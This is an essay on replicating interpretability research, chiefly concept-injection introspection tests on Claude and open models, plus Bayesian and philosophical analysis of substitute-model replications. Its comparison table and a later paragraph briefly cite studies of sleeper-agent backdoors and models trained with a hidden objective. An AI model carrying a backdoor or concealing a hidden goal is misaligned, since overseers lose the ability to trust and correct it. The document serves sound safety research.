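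A second Claude model graded the replies by a simpler rule. A reply passed if it was coherent, identified the right concept or a closely related one, and claimed to detect an injected thought before or while naming that concept. A reply that opened with "Bread" and then called it the injected thought failed, because the model could have inferred the concept from its own first word.

Opus 4.1 did best with an injection about two thirds of the way through its layers, at strength 2 or 4. A rate of 20% over 50 trials has a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%, and the true rate may be somewhat lower because Lindsey picked the best of many settings. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect a thought.

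Lindsey checked several less interesting explanations. Injection did not make the model answer yes more often to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. The model might also have reported detecting a thought just as a way to mention the concept, so Lindsey changed the question to let it name any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections. Injecting random directions led to detections in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength. But the result depends on the explanation at the start. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

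Lindsey prefers a modest explanation, that the model may have a mechanism that reacts when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. Once the model detects an anomaly, it is unsurprising that it names the concept, because steering makes models talk about the concept anyway. The mechanism must have developed for some other purpose, since nobody injects concepts during training. Lindsey also found no net success in the models he tested before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. He leaves open whether the differences between the finished models come from this stage, earlier training, or both.

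### The replications side by side

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) state in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they could not replicate the experiment directly because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model. Anyone can send Claude the messages, but injecting a concept requires access to its activations.

The largest replication, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), used 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. One was Llama 3.1 405B, on which another researcher had no successes in a small version of the test. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a Llama model about a fiftieth of that size. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized Qwen model using its probabilities instead of its replies. A different researcher ran a logit test on 14 open models to check whether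 injection simply makes them more likely to answer yes.

| Test | Model | Concepts | Layers | Strengths | Measure | Result | Without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, size undisclosed | 50 | Best at about two thirds of the depth | 1–8 | Claims an injection and names the concept | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | 20–90 of 126 | 7–10 | Claims an injection / also names the concept | 4.3–31.7% / 0.7–12.9%, depending on layer | 0 of 50 |
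| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 821 | 20–90 | 3.5–6 | Same | 3.6–53.9% / 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Small test on the same Llama | Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit weights | 2 | 84, later also 70, 90 and 100 | 5–18 | Claims an injection and names the concept | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 | 21–42 of 64 | 20 | Probability of "yes" | 0.3%, or 39.9% after an explanatory text | 0.2%, or 0.8% |
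| Hahami and colleagues, detection | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0–30 of 32 | 1–5 | Shift towards "yes", compared with unrelated questions | No difference | Not applicable |
| Hahami and colleagues, location | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0–20 of 32 | 2–20 | Picks the injected sentence out of ten | Up to 88% | 10% expected by chance |
| Logit test | 14 models from five families | 50 | Seven depths | 3.5–6 | Shift towards "yes", compared with factual questions | None on average, large in some models | Not applicable |
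| Singh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5-72B | Several | Best found for each model | Best found for each model | Distinguishes an injection from a suggestive prompt | Not reliably | Few false alarms in the models that detected injections |

The same strength value means different things in the two studies because Hahami and colleagues first scaled every direction to length 1, while Lederman and Mahowald used the raw difference between activations.

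### Two opposite results on Llama 3.1 405B

The small test used the concepts "love" and "all caps", five strengths and two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials of each combination. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherent text that did not mention the concept. Above a strength of about 11, it named the concept, but the text was nonsense. The researcher then tried more strengths around this point and three other layers without success, and tentatively concluded that introspection as Lindsey measures it comes from Anthropic's particular post-training in a very large model.

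Lederman and Mahowald's results on the same model make that conclusion hard to accept. Llama's rate of claimed detections fell from 31.7% of injections at layer 30 to 4.3% at layer 70. Its rate of naming the right concept fell from 12.9% at layer 30 to 0.7% at layer 80. The small test ran mainly at layer 84 because Claude had done best at about two thirds of its depth, but that depth was apparently close to the worst for Llama.

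If the 0.7% rate also held at layer 84, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. But Lederman and Mahowald's percentages exclude incoherent replies, which are common at late layers. If only half of the 400 replies had been coherent, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 25%. The two results are therefore compatible even if neither team made a mistake.

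Using only two concepts weakens the null result further, because success varies between concepts. If every concept worked in 20% of trials at the right strength, 20 trials of one concept would almost certainly include a success. But in the extreme case where a fifth of concepts always worked and the rest never did, two concepts picked at random would both fail 64% of the time, however many trials the researcher ran. Both concepts had worked on Claude, but that doesn't show they would work on Llama.

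The researcher also names two technical differences. The test stored the model's weights in 8 bits to fit it on rented hardware, and this rounding may have disturbed the activations. The injection code also differed from Anthropic's. No direct comparison supports either explanation. Testing the first would require running the same trials with and without the rounding.

Some of the gap may come from the grading. Lederman and Mahowald told their grader to be very lenient about the concept, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow". They also accepted the claim and the word in either order. Under Lindsey's rule, their 12.9% would probably shrink, but not to zero. Rerunning the small test at layer 30 with a few dozen concepts would settle most of this.

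### A smaller model that can locate the injection

Hahami and colleagues got their best results with a much easier question. They showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into the activations of one, and had the model complete a reply that began by stating that a concept had been injected and ended with "It is located in SENTENCE". When they injected at layer 2, the model's most likely number was correct 88% of the time. In a related test with two injected sentences, the model picked the more strongly injected one up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

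The small model's result does not conflict with the null result on the 405B model, because the test on the small model did not require it to detect an injection or identify its content. Its successes were also limited to injections at layers 0 to 5, with accuracy falling to chance in later layers. Nobody has run the location test on the larger model.

Hahami and colleagues' analysis suggests how the small model identifies the injected sentence. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to that sentence. Later layers gradually turned this into a number, while the injected signal faded. In a version with five sentences, the team could read off the correct answer in 28% of cases at layer 4 and 60% by layer 12, before accuracy levelled off at 72% around layer 20. A late injection therefore leaves too few layers to work out the answer. The team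 thinks ordinary attention to something unusual would be enough, without a special introspection circuit. A useful control would be to ask the model which sentence seems odd, without mentioning injections. If it chose the same sentence just as often, the original result would be little evidence that it knows its own states.

### Does injection just make "yes" more likely?

The main rival explanation is that injection disturbs the model, making it more likely to answer yes to almost any question. The steering continues during the reply and then pushes the model to name the injected concept. Such a reply could pass Lindsey's grading without any introspection.

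To test the first step, one can measure the shift on a question *q*,

Δ(q) = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without

and compare the detection question with a factual question whose answer is no. If the model detects the injection, Δ should be larger for the detection question. If injection just favours "yes", the two shifts should be about equal.

Hahami and colleagues found that injection in Llama 3.1 8B shifted answers toward "yes" almost equally on the detection question and on unrelated questions. Without injection, the logit for "no" on the detection question was 3.96 higher than the logit for "yes", which gives "yes" about 2% of the probability shared by the two answers. The strongest injection at layer 0 shifted the difference toward "yes" by 3.19, raising that share to about 32%. The team's accuracy measure corrects for the model's initial preference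 for "no". By that measure, the model detected 97% of these injections, even though it would still usually have answered "no". On questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", the same injection produced a shift of 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

The logit test on 14 models gave less uniform results. The average difference between the two shifts was 0.01, but individual models ranged from −2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to +4.14 for one with 1.7 billion. The published 95% interval for the average, −0.14 to +0.16, is much too narrow for a sample of 14 models that vary this much, so it probably treats individual injections as the sample. The test also averaged over all layers and strengths, which would hide an ability that appears only at a few layers. The average near zero therefore does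 not rule out that some of these models can detect an injection.

In a more convincing result from the same test, injection moved answers towards yes on questions a model had confidently answered no, and towards no on questions it had confidently answered yes. Injection therefore seems to make these models less certain of the answers they would otherwise have given. In another part of the test, the researcher asked about a specific concept, such as oceans, and injected either that concept or a very different one. None of the 14 models answered yes significantly more when the concept matched.

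Lindsey compared only how often Claude answered yes to the unrelated factual questions, which can miss a large shift toward "yes". If "no" leads by 10 logits, a shift of 4 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model will still almost always answer no. If "no" leads by only 1, the same shift raises "yes" from 27% to 95%. A general loss of certainty could therefore change the answer to the detection question without changing the answers to the factual ones. Whether this happened in Claude depends on how confidently it answered each question before the injection, which Lindsey did not report.

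Lederman and Mahowald made the control questions more like the real one. For example, they told Qwen3-235B that in half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it could feel them. With injections at layer 30 and the highest strength, it answered yes in 29% of coherent replies. It also answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A sizeable part of the detection rate is therefore probably bias from this kind of prompt. But in the layers they selected for closer study, the rate was always higher for the real question than for the control questions.

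They also asked the model whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as when the question was about itself. An earlier version of their paper treated the gap at the remaining layers as evidence of direct access to internal states. They have since lost confidence in that reading because the question about another model used a much longer prompt. When they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, its yes rate also fell at the early layers. A shorter prompt about another model restored some of the gap, but it used an unfamiliar chat format.

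### Detection without identification

Even if some detection is real, the model may not be able to identify what it has detected. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and 75% of them were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words.

Stopping the steering at the end of the question barely changed how often Qwen reported an injection, but Qwen named the right concept much less often when the steering was applied at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, in one setting after about 43 words compared with 12 for wrong guesses. Both results are consistent with the model first detecting an anomaly and continued steering then leading it to the word.

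A third experiment less clearly supports a separation between detection and identification. The researchers replaced the model's fixed "Ok." with the concept word, so the word was already in the conversation. At layer 40, this raised Llama's detection rate from 28.7% to 36.5% and its rate of correct identification from 8.1% to 17.4%. Identification improved far more in relative terms, but detection improved too, so the two are not fully separate.

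If this account is right, Lindsey's single success rate combines genuine detection with naming a word that comes mostly from the steering. An open model that often detects injections but guesses "apple" would score close to zero under his rule.

### A signal that rarely reaches the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude the effect of continued steering. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of the conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about it. Any effect had to come from activations that the model had stored for the earlier text.

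With the standard explanation, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change that a researcher sampling a few hundred replies would almost certainly miss. The team then added a text that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With that text, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. In logits, the shift grew from about 0.4 to about 4.4, so the text greatly strengthened the effect itself and did not just make an existing shift easier to see.

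The team applied the output matrix to earlier layers, as in logit inspection, and found that the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in both of their models when the model denied an injection. In their factual controls, injection usually made "yes" less likely inside the model, which a general push towards "yes" would not easily explain.

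Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' own controls are weaker evidence on this point. Answer probabilities for factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but they started so close to 0% or 100% that a large shift in logits could have gone unnoticed. For questions the model often gets wrong, they moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they moved more than for the question about injection.

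The model could also identify some concepts from a numbered list. It almost always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about which of the nine concepts had been injected, out of a possible 3.17. An impulse to write the concept word can't explain these results, because the order of the list changed between trials and the steering had been turned off. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering may persist without the model recognising them as such, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

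The effect of the prompt does not carry over between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average of accuracy on trials with an injection and accuracy on trials without one was 75.2% when the prompt left out the explanatory text, but only 37.9% when the prompt included it. A replicator who uses the best prompt from one model could therefore get a null result on another.

### An injected thought or an odd prompt?

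Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a change to their activations from an unusual input. In some trials they injected a concept into the activations, and in others they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B first reproduced the usual pattern, detecting a fair number of injections and raising few false alarms. But both models also reported an injection when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt.

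That result alone means little, because the models could only report an injection or no intervention. When the team added a third option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B detected very little in either version of the test.

This suggests that these models detect that something is unusual without identifying its source. Lindsey's own explanation also involves detecting anomalies, so the dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues say it requires a separate process that monitors the model's other computations, and they argue that testing answers alone cannot establish that such a process exists.

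In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated word while Claude read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking of. All the Claude models performed both tasks well above chance, so the injection did not simply replace the text. But neither task requires the model to judge whether an idea came from the text or from an injection.

### What a test on Claude could settle

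A commenter and the researcher who reported the null result on Llama discussed whether more tests on open models could help. The commenter suggested that the logit test on 14 models explained the apparent introspection without post-training playing any role. The researcher replied that the test included no Anthropic model, so it could not be evidence against the idea that Anthropic's post-training matters. The researcher added that the decisive experiment would be to ask Claude about one concept while injecting another, which only someone at Anthropic could do. The commenter agreed, but thought that similar false-positive rates in Claude and large open models made a common explanation more likely.

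They are right about Claude, but the same reasoning applies to the null result. It also included no Anthropic model, so it can't show that Anthropic's post-training is responsible. The general claim is easier to test. Lederman and Mahowald's results make it unlikely that only Claude reports injections, although they leave open how much of this reporting is introspection.

Open models can also show how post-training affects a model's answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a 2026 study of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B by Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey. In Gemma, one set of features produces "no" by default, and other features that respond to an injection can suppress that answer. Removing directions linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The ability to detect injections was absent before post-training. Claude may report more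 injections than some open models because its default "no" is weaker, but testing that would require the same intervention on Claude.

Anthropic could test the rival explanations with Lindsey's existing setup by publishing the logits for the detection and control questions and adding the mismatched concepts. If Claude answered yes mainly when the concept matched, a general loss of certainty could not explain its answers. Claude might still be unable to tell an injected concept from one suggested by the prompt, so the test would also need Singh and colleagues' third option.

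## What each kind of gap does to the claim

Tests on Llama and Qwen could not establish what happens inside Claude, and most of the other replications had a similar limit. Each team replaced something the original researchers had, and the replacement determined which claim the result could test. The table compares the main cases by the scope of the claim, which can be a specific model, a kind of model, or a method.

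| Case and gap | What the replicators did | Scope tested | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact against prompt: many prompts failed the study's own filter | Filtered them again and ran them on the original weights | Specific model | The heads suppress the false word in GPT-2 Small; where the model stores the fact is doubtful |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped: doubtful data label | Retrained on both datasets and compared the weights | Specific model | The label is very probably wrong |
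| StylEx: no training code | Ported the released model and retrained a tiny one | Specific model | The attribute search works on the released model; the benefit of training with the classifier is untested |
| LICO: incomplete, contradictory code | Wrote the missing parts from the paper | Method | The paper and code together do not yield the published gains |
| *Towards Monosemanticity*: no language model or dictionary | Trained SAEs on other one-layer models | Method | SAEs find many interpretable features in small models; the original dictionary is untested |
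| Modular addition: other architectures and training lengths | Retrained under controlled changes | Kind of model | Circular representations recur, but details depend on the set-up |
| Hidden objective: closed model | Rebuilt it on Llama from the original documents | Kind of model | The trained habits carry over; a general objective may not |
| Sleeper agent: closed model and dictionary | Changed the model, data and dictionary together | Method | The method finds features tied to the backdoor text, which may not drive the backdoor |
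| Backdoor self-awareness: smaller model, altered training | Trained Gemma twice, with different flaws | Kind of model | Very little either way |
| Rhyme planning: closed model and CLT | Steered and patched open models | Kind of model | Planning at the newline is not general; some preparation for the rhyme is common |
| Introspection: closed model | Injected concepts into open models | Kind of model | Other models report injections too; how far this is introspection is unclear |

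Only in the first three cases did the main evidence come from the original network.

### How much a result should change belief

It is tempting to say that a test on another model has no bearing at all on the original. But if Claude plans its rhymes, other language models are at least somewhat more likely to plan theirs, so a search of those models provides indirect evidence about Claude. Its strength depends on three probabilities:

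- *t* is the chance that the substitute has the mechanism if the claim about the original is true;
- *d* is the chance that the test detects the mechanism when it is there;
- *f* is the chance of a positive result when it is not.

A true claim can lead to a positive result through a real detection or a false alarm:

P(positive | claim true) = td + (1 − t)f

If the claim is false, the model assumes that the substitute lacks the mechanism too, which leaves only false alarms:

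P(positive | claim false) = f

For someone who starts with a belief *p* in the claim, Bayes' rule gives

P(claim true | positive) = p[td + (1 − t)f] / (p[td + (1 − t)f] + (1 − p)f)

For a failure, one minus each of the two probabilities takes its place.

In this invented example, the prior belief in the claim is *p* = 0.7, a test detects a real effect with probability *d* = 0.9, and it gives a false positive with probability *f* = 0.05. The probability that a true claim also holds in the model tested is *t*, which is 1 with the original weights. A failure then has probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, so belief falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.285), or about 0.20. With a substitute model at *t* = 0.3, a true claim gives a positive result with probability 0.27 + 0.035 = 0.305. A failure then has probability 0.695 even if the claim is true, so belief falls only to about 0.63.

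| t | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original weights) | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Substitution therefore weakens the evidence from failures much more than the evidence from successes. At *t* = 0.3, about 70% of tests would fail if the claim were true and 95% would fail if it were false, so a failure is only weak evidence against the claim. A success is still six times as likely if the claim is true, because only 5% of tests would succeed if it were false.

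This advantage disappears when the substitute can show the effect for other reasons. With *f* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.3, a success raises belief from 0.70 only to 0.79, and a failure lowers it to 0.63. Some of the introspection tests may have this problem, since injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B also made it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Rebuilt model organisms may have it too, if a method succeeds only because narrow fine-tuning left an obvious trace.

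A failed replication is also stronger evidence against a claim when the claim is broad. If nearly all language models choose their rhymes at the newline, *t* should be close to 1. At *t* = 0.95, a failure would lower belief in that claim from 0.70 to 0.26. The same failure might lower belief in a claim about Claude alone only to 0.63. One therefore has to establish which version of the claim a replication tested before judging whether it failed.

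A poor test on the original weights can be as uninformative as a good test on a poor substitute. Whether *t* = 1 and *d* = 0.3 or *t* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.9, belief ends at 0.63 after a failure and 0.93 after a success. A replicator can't tell from the result alone which of the two was low, but can measure *d* fairly directly and mostly has to justify *t* by argument.

### What could justify a value of t?

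None of the cases in the table has a measured *t*. When replicators retrain a network, *t* includes the chance that they trained it long enough. When they use a different model, they need a reason to expect that it has the mechanism.

Trott offers some guidance by listing what might carry over between models: function, timing, position, relations to other components, and place in the geometry of the weights. He borrows the approach from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about types of cell even though the wiring differs between animals. He thinks two circuits need only share a function to count as the same, though agreement on the other points should increase confidence. His best example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Induction heads in different models match in function, timing, relations and relative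 depth. They also suggest what to look for in other mechanisms that might generalise. They work on tokens, the units that the model processes, and directly help it predict the next one. The same operation may also extend to more abstract kinds of repetition.

By that standard, rhyme planning is a weaker candidate, since it helps only with verse. Detecting injected thoughts is weaker still, since no training task requires it. These are reasons for a lower *t*, but they don't determine its value.

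To track previous-token heads in Pythia, Trott averaged, for each head, the share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence. He computed this on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints of each of the 36 Pythia runs, and followed the highest-scoring head in each run. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start flat and rise at about the same step correlate strongly. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions differed between seeds, and differed more between sizes.

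The results imply that *t* depends on the version of the claim. Within the Pythia family, *t* is close to 1 for the claim that some head attends to the preceding token after a few billion tokens of training, but much lower if the claim names the layer, even for another seed of the same model. Trott's figures do not cover other families. He also notes that the models available to researchers aren't a representative sample of possible models, since most exist because of particular research or commercial interests. A mechanism's frequency among open models may therefore be a poor guide to its frequency among closed ones.

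Still, such frequencies give some guidance. Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 open models relied on the newline for its rhyme, so someone testing a fifteenth might reasonably start with a *t* of around 0.1. But it would be circular to use the other 13 models' failures to justify a low *t* and then cite that low *t* to dismiss the same failures.

### Auxiliary assumptions

The difficulty of telling a low *t* from a low *d* is a case of an old problem in the philosophy of science. A hypothesis predicts an observation only together with further assumptions, known as auxiliary assumptions. For a test on a substitute, the reasoning is roughly

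claim + the substitute shares the mechanism + the test can detect it + the code is correct → positive result

If the result is negative, at least one item on the left is false, but logic alone is not enough to tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this "holist underdetermination" and traces it to Pierre Duhem and to W. V. O. Quine, who extended the problem from scientific theories to all claims to knowledge. It is also a practical problem in interpretability. Jacopin's coding error showed that a faulty auxiliary assumption can produce a false positive as easily as a false negative.

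*Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology* (Earp and Trafimow, 2015) describes a Researcher B who follows Researcher A's methods as closely as possible but gets a different result. Either researcher may have made a mistake. The effect may also be real but depend on conditions that nobody has identified, or on skills that take years to acquire. The paper quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wrote that with enough imagination anyone can save any theory by adjusting the background assumptions. Even Karl Popper, who made falsifiability the mark of science, accepted that no disproof is conclusive.

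In Earp and Trafimow's view, a replication can be informative without being decisive, and enough negative results should lead a reasonable scientist to doubt a theory that makes precise predictions. Likewise, in the probability model, a failure at *t* = 0.3 should lower belief in the claim a little without refuting it.

### Is a test on a substitute a replication?

Methodologists disagree about whether a study with a deliberately different set-up counts as a replication, and how much it is worth. Hudson, a philosopher who defends the distinction between exact and conceptual replication, lists several authors who want scientists to aim for exact replications and several who prioritize conceptual ones. Earp and Trafimow say that a close replication can increase confidence in a finding, while a conceptual one can increase confidence in the theory behind it.

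Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, think the distinction is unhelpful. They count a study as a replication only if a positive result would increase confidence in the earlier claim and a negative one would reduce it. Many so-called conceptual replications fail the second condition, because researchers would at most treat a negative result as a limit on where the effect occurs. Nosek and Errington call such studies generalisability tests.

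Nosek and Errington's definition fits the probability model well. At *t* = 0.1, a success raises belief from 0.70 to 0.86 but a failure lowers it only to 0.68, so the study is close to a pure generalisability test. Most open-model tests of abilities reported in Claude are probably generalisability tests of the claim about Claude, although the same experiments can be replications of a claim about language models in general. Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit to whether a study counts as a replication before they see the result, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss a failure as "not really a replication" and accept a success from the same design.

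In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) argues that a replication draws a new sample of the components of an experiment that researchers treat as random factors, in order to assess how reliable the experiment is. A random factor is one whose values stand for a larger population, as the participants in a psychology study usually do. He concludes that the notion of conceptual replication is confused and that the debate about its merits should be dissolved.

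Whether a test on a different model counts as a replication depends on which models the original claim covers. If Lindsey and colleagues' claim is only about Claude 3.5 Haiku, testing it on new poems would be a replication, but testing it on a new model would not. If they studied Claude as an example of large language models, replacing it with Llama is much like repeating an experiment with new participants.

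Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, argues that the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is meaningful and that Machery merely changes what the words mean. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, find his account too restrictive about what one may generalise from a replication. But on both Machery's view and Nosek and Errington's, classifying a test on a substitute requires knowing how widely the original claim was meant to apply. If the original paper leaves that open, two readers can reasonably disagree about the classification. The chapter *Replication Studies* gives the example of an effect found in Germany and tested in the Netherlands. A researcher who sees no relevant difference between the countries would call the test a direct replication, while a peer who sees one would call it conceptual.

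### When is "the substitute was too small" a fair reply?

Sometimes a failed replication reveals a real limit on a finding. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's experiment showing that a frog's vagus nerve releases a chemical that inhibits the heart. Later attempts failed, including some of his own. He had used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts are much less sensitive to the chemical. This explanation was more than an excuse because it led to a prediction that could have failed, and further tests supported it.

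When a replication fails, the claim's defenders may reply that the substitute model was too small. This is fair if there is independent evidence that size matters and if they say which larger model should show the effect. Hanna and Ameisen's results on "a" and "an" are such evidence for planning in general, since larger Qwen models prepared for the coming noun more reliably. The reply is weaker for the newline, which mattered in Gemma 2 9B but hardly at all in Llama 3.1 70B. If defenders raise the required size after every failure, for instance by saying that 70 billion parameters are also too few, no result on an open model could count against the claim.

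The best way to deal with such an excuse is to test it, as the second Othello team did by switching to the stronger original model.

According to Nosek and Errington, if repeated failures lead only to narrower claims, the range of conditions in which the effect should appear keeps shrinking until the theory yields no predictions. They contrast this with a healthy research programme, in which the effect recurs despite differences in conditions that shouldn't matter, and researchers get better at predicting where it will be absent.

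A defender who would have counted a success as strong confirmation can't consistently dismiss a failure because the substitute model was too small. Calling the model too small means that *t* was low, and the same low *t* has to apply to successes. Someone who sets *t* at 0.1 after a failure should accept that a success on that model would have raised their belief only to 0.86, not to 0.98.

If size is the obstacle, testing more small models won't help much. Suppose five substitutes all fail, each with *t* = 0.3 and the other values as before. If each model has an independent chance of having the mechanism, belief falls from 0.70 to 0.33. If all five have it or all five lack it, because they are all on the same side of some threshold, belief falls only to 0.62. One test on a much larger model would probably be more informative than four more tests on small ones.

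### Measuring d with positive controls

A positive control is a test with a known answer that shows whether a method can detect an effect when one exists. Ma and Rui's patches at the last word of the first line were the positive control for their test at the newline. The linear probes in the Othello study were only a partial control, because they showed that there was something for the SAE to find but not that an SAE of that kind could find it.

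A replicator needs several controls to estimate *d*. If a method finds nine out of ten known mechanisms, the estimate is 0.9, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.98. At *t* = 1, a failure would lower belief from 0.70 to 0.50 at the bottom of that interval and to about 0.05 at the top. The controls also have to be about as hard as the real task. Goodfire's comparison of two-digit years is not hard enough if the real task is to find a rhyme plan. If the replicator plants a strong effect as a control, the estimate of *d* will usually be too high.

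### Estimating f with random baselines

A random baseline tests whether the method reports a mechanism in a network that can't have learned one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper proposes a comparable check for interpretability. The researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network and on *B* copies with random weights, then computes

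p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If a replicator counts a result as positive only when *p* is 0.05 or less, random computation produces a positive at most 5% of the time, which caps this part of *f*. Twenty copies are enough to reach that threshold, since the lowest possible *p* is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to linear probes, using 100 random copies of the network. Probes on BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews well above chance at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the vectors for individual tokens and survives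 a pass through random layers.

In a third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on the place names. This time the random copies kept the trained token vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. So the model learns something about geography beyond what its token vectors contain, but comparing the probes with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

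A replicator therefore has to choose a baseline that suits the claim. Fully random weights show what the architecture and the input can produce without training. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomizing the rest isolates what the later layers add. Neither baseline covers the other part of *f*, the cases where a trained substitute shows the effect for the wrong reason. The best comparison for those cases is a trained model without the mechanism. For the rebuilt model organism, this was ordinary Llama, which produced a false confession to a hidden objective. A random network could not have revealed that false alarm.

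### When two different answers are both right

Even with good values for *d* and *f*, two teams can find different mechanisms in the same model without either making a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. One team switches off B, sees that the network still works, and reports A as the circuit. Another team switches off A and reports B. Both circuits match the network on every input and are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one to report.

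A different intervention can distinguish these circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output changes to 1, which the circuit with only B does not predict. Setting B to 1 instead also changes the output to 1, which the circuit with only A does not predict. Only the circuit with both A and B predicts both outcomes.

A replicator who finds B where the original paper reported A should therefore not count this as a failure until someone has run such a test. Counting it as one would make *d* look lower than it is and could discredit a correct, though incomplete, description. The paper argues that redundancy of this kind is common in neural networks. If so, some failed replications of circuits may have reported a different working route from the one in the original paper.

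## How to report a partial replication

Replicators who find a different circuit from the published one, or no circuit at all, have to make clear in the write-up which claims they tested. Several venues welcome such studies, but most give no guidance on using a different model from the original.

### What venues ask for

NeurIPS has made the ML Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its December 2026 meeting. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* lists partial replications and failures to reproduce as welcome outcomes, alongside confirmations. A paper must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with open review. The challenge's committee then mainly checks that the paper suits the track. NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it. In the announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers call reproducibility "not a binary outcome"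 and ask for a clear account of what replicators tried and found.

The track covers papers from top conferences and journals since 2025. Read literally, this excludes much of the work on closed models, because Anthropic published its findings on rhyme planning and introspection on its own site.

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, runs a reproducibility challenge specifically for interpretability. Participants revisit a published paper under one or more of four themes:

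- baselines, which includes adding random or trivial comparisons and tuning existing ones properly;
- ablation, which means removing parts of a method to see which ones produce the result;
- generalisability to other models, tasks or software;
- benchmarking and evaluation, for example with different metrics or human judges.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* encourages negative results under all four themes. It also asks for controls and effect sizes, and limits submissions to six pages. The ablation theme assumes that participants have the original code.

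ReScience C, a journal for replications of computational research, requires new source code and either substantial evidence that the results replicate or an explanation of why they don't. Authors who report a failure must have tried to contact the original researchers. The journal then contacts those researchers too, and invites its readers to look for errors in the new code. It doesn't accept replications by the original researchers or their close collaborators, a rule that would probably have excluded the rebuilt auditing model on Llama. The journal uses title prefixes to mark a replication as successful (Re) or failed (¬Re), and it has no prefix for a partial replication.

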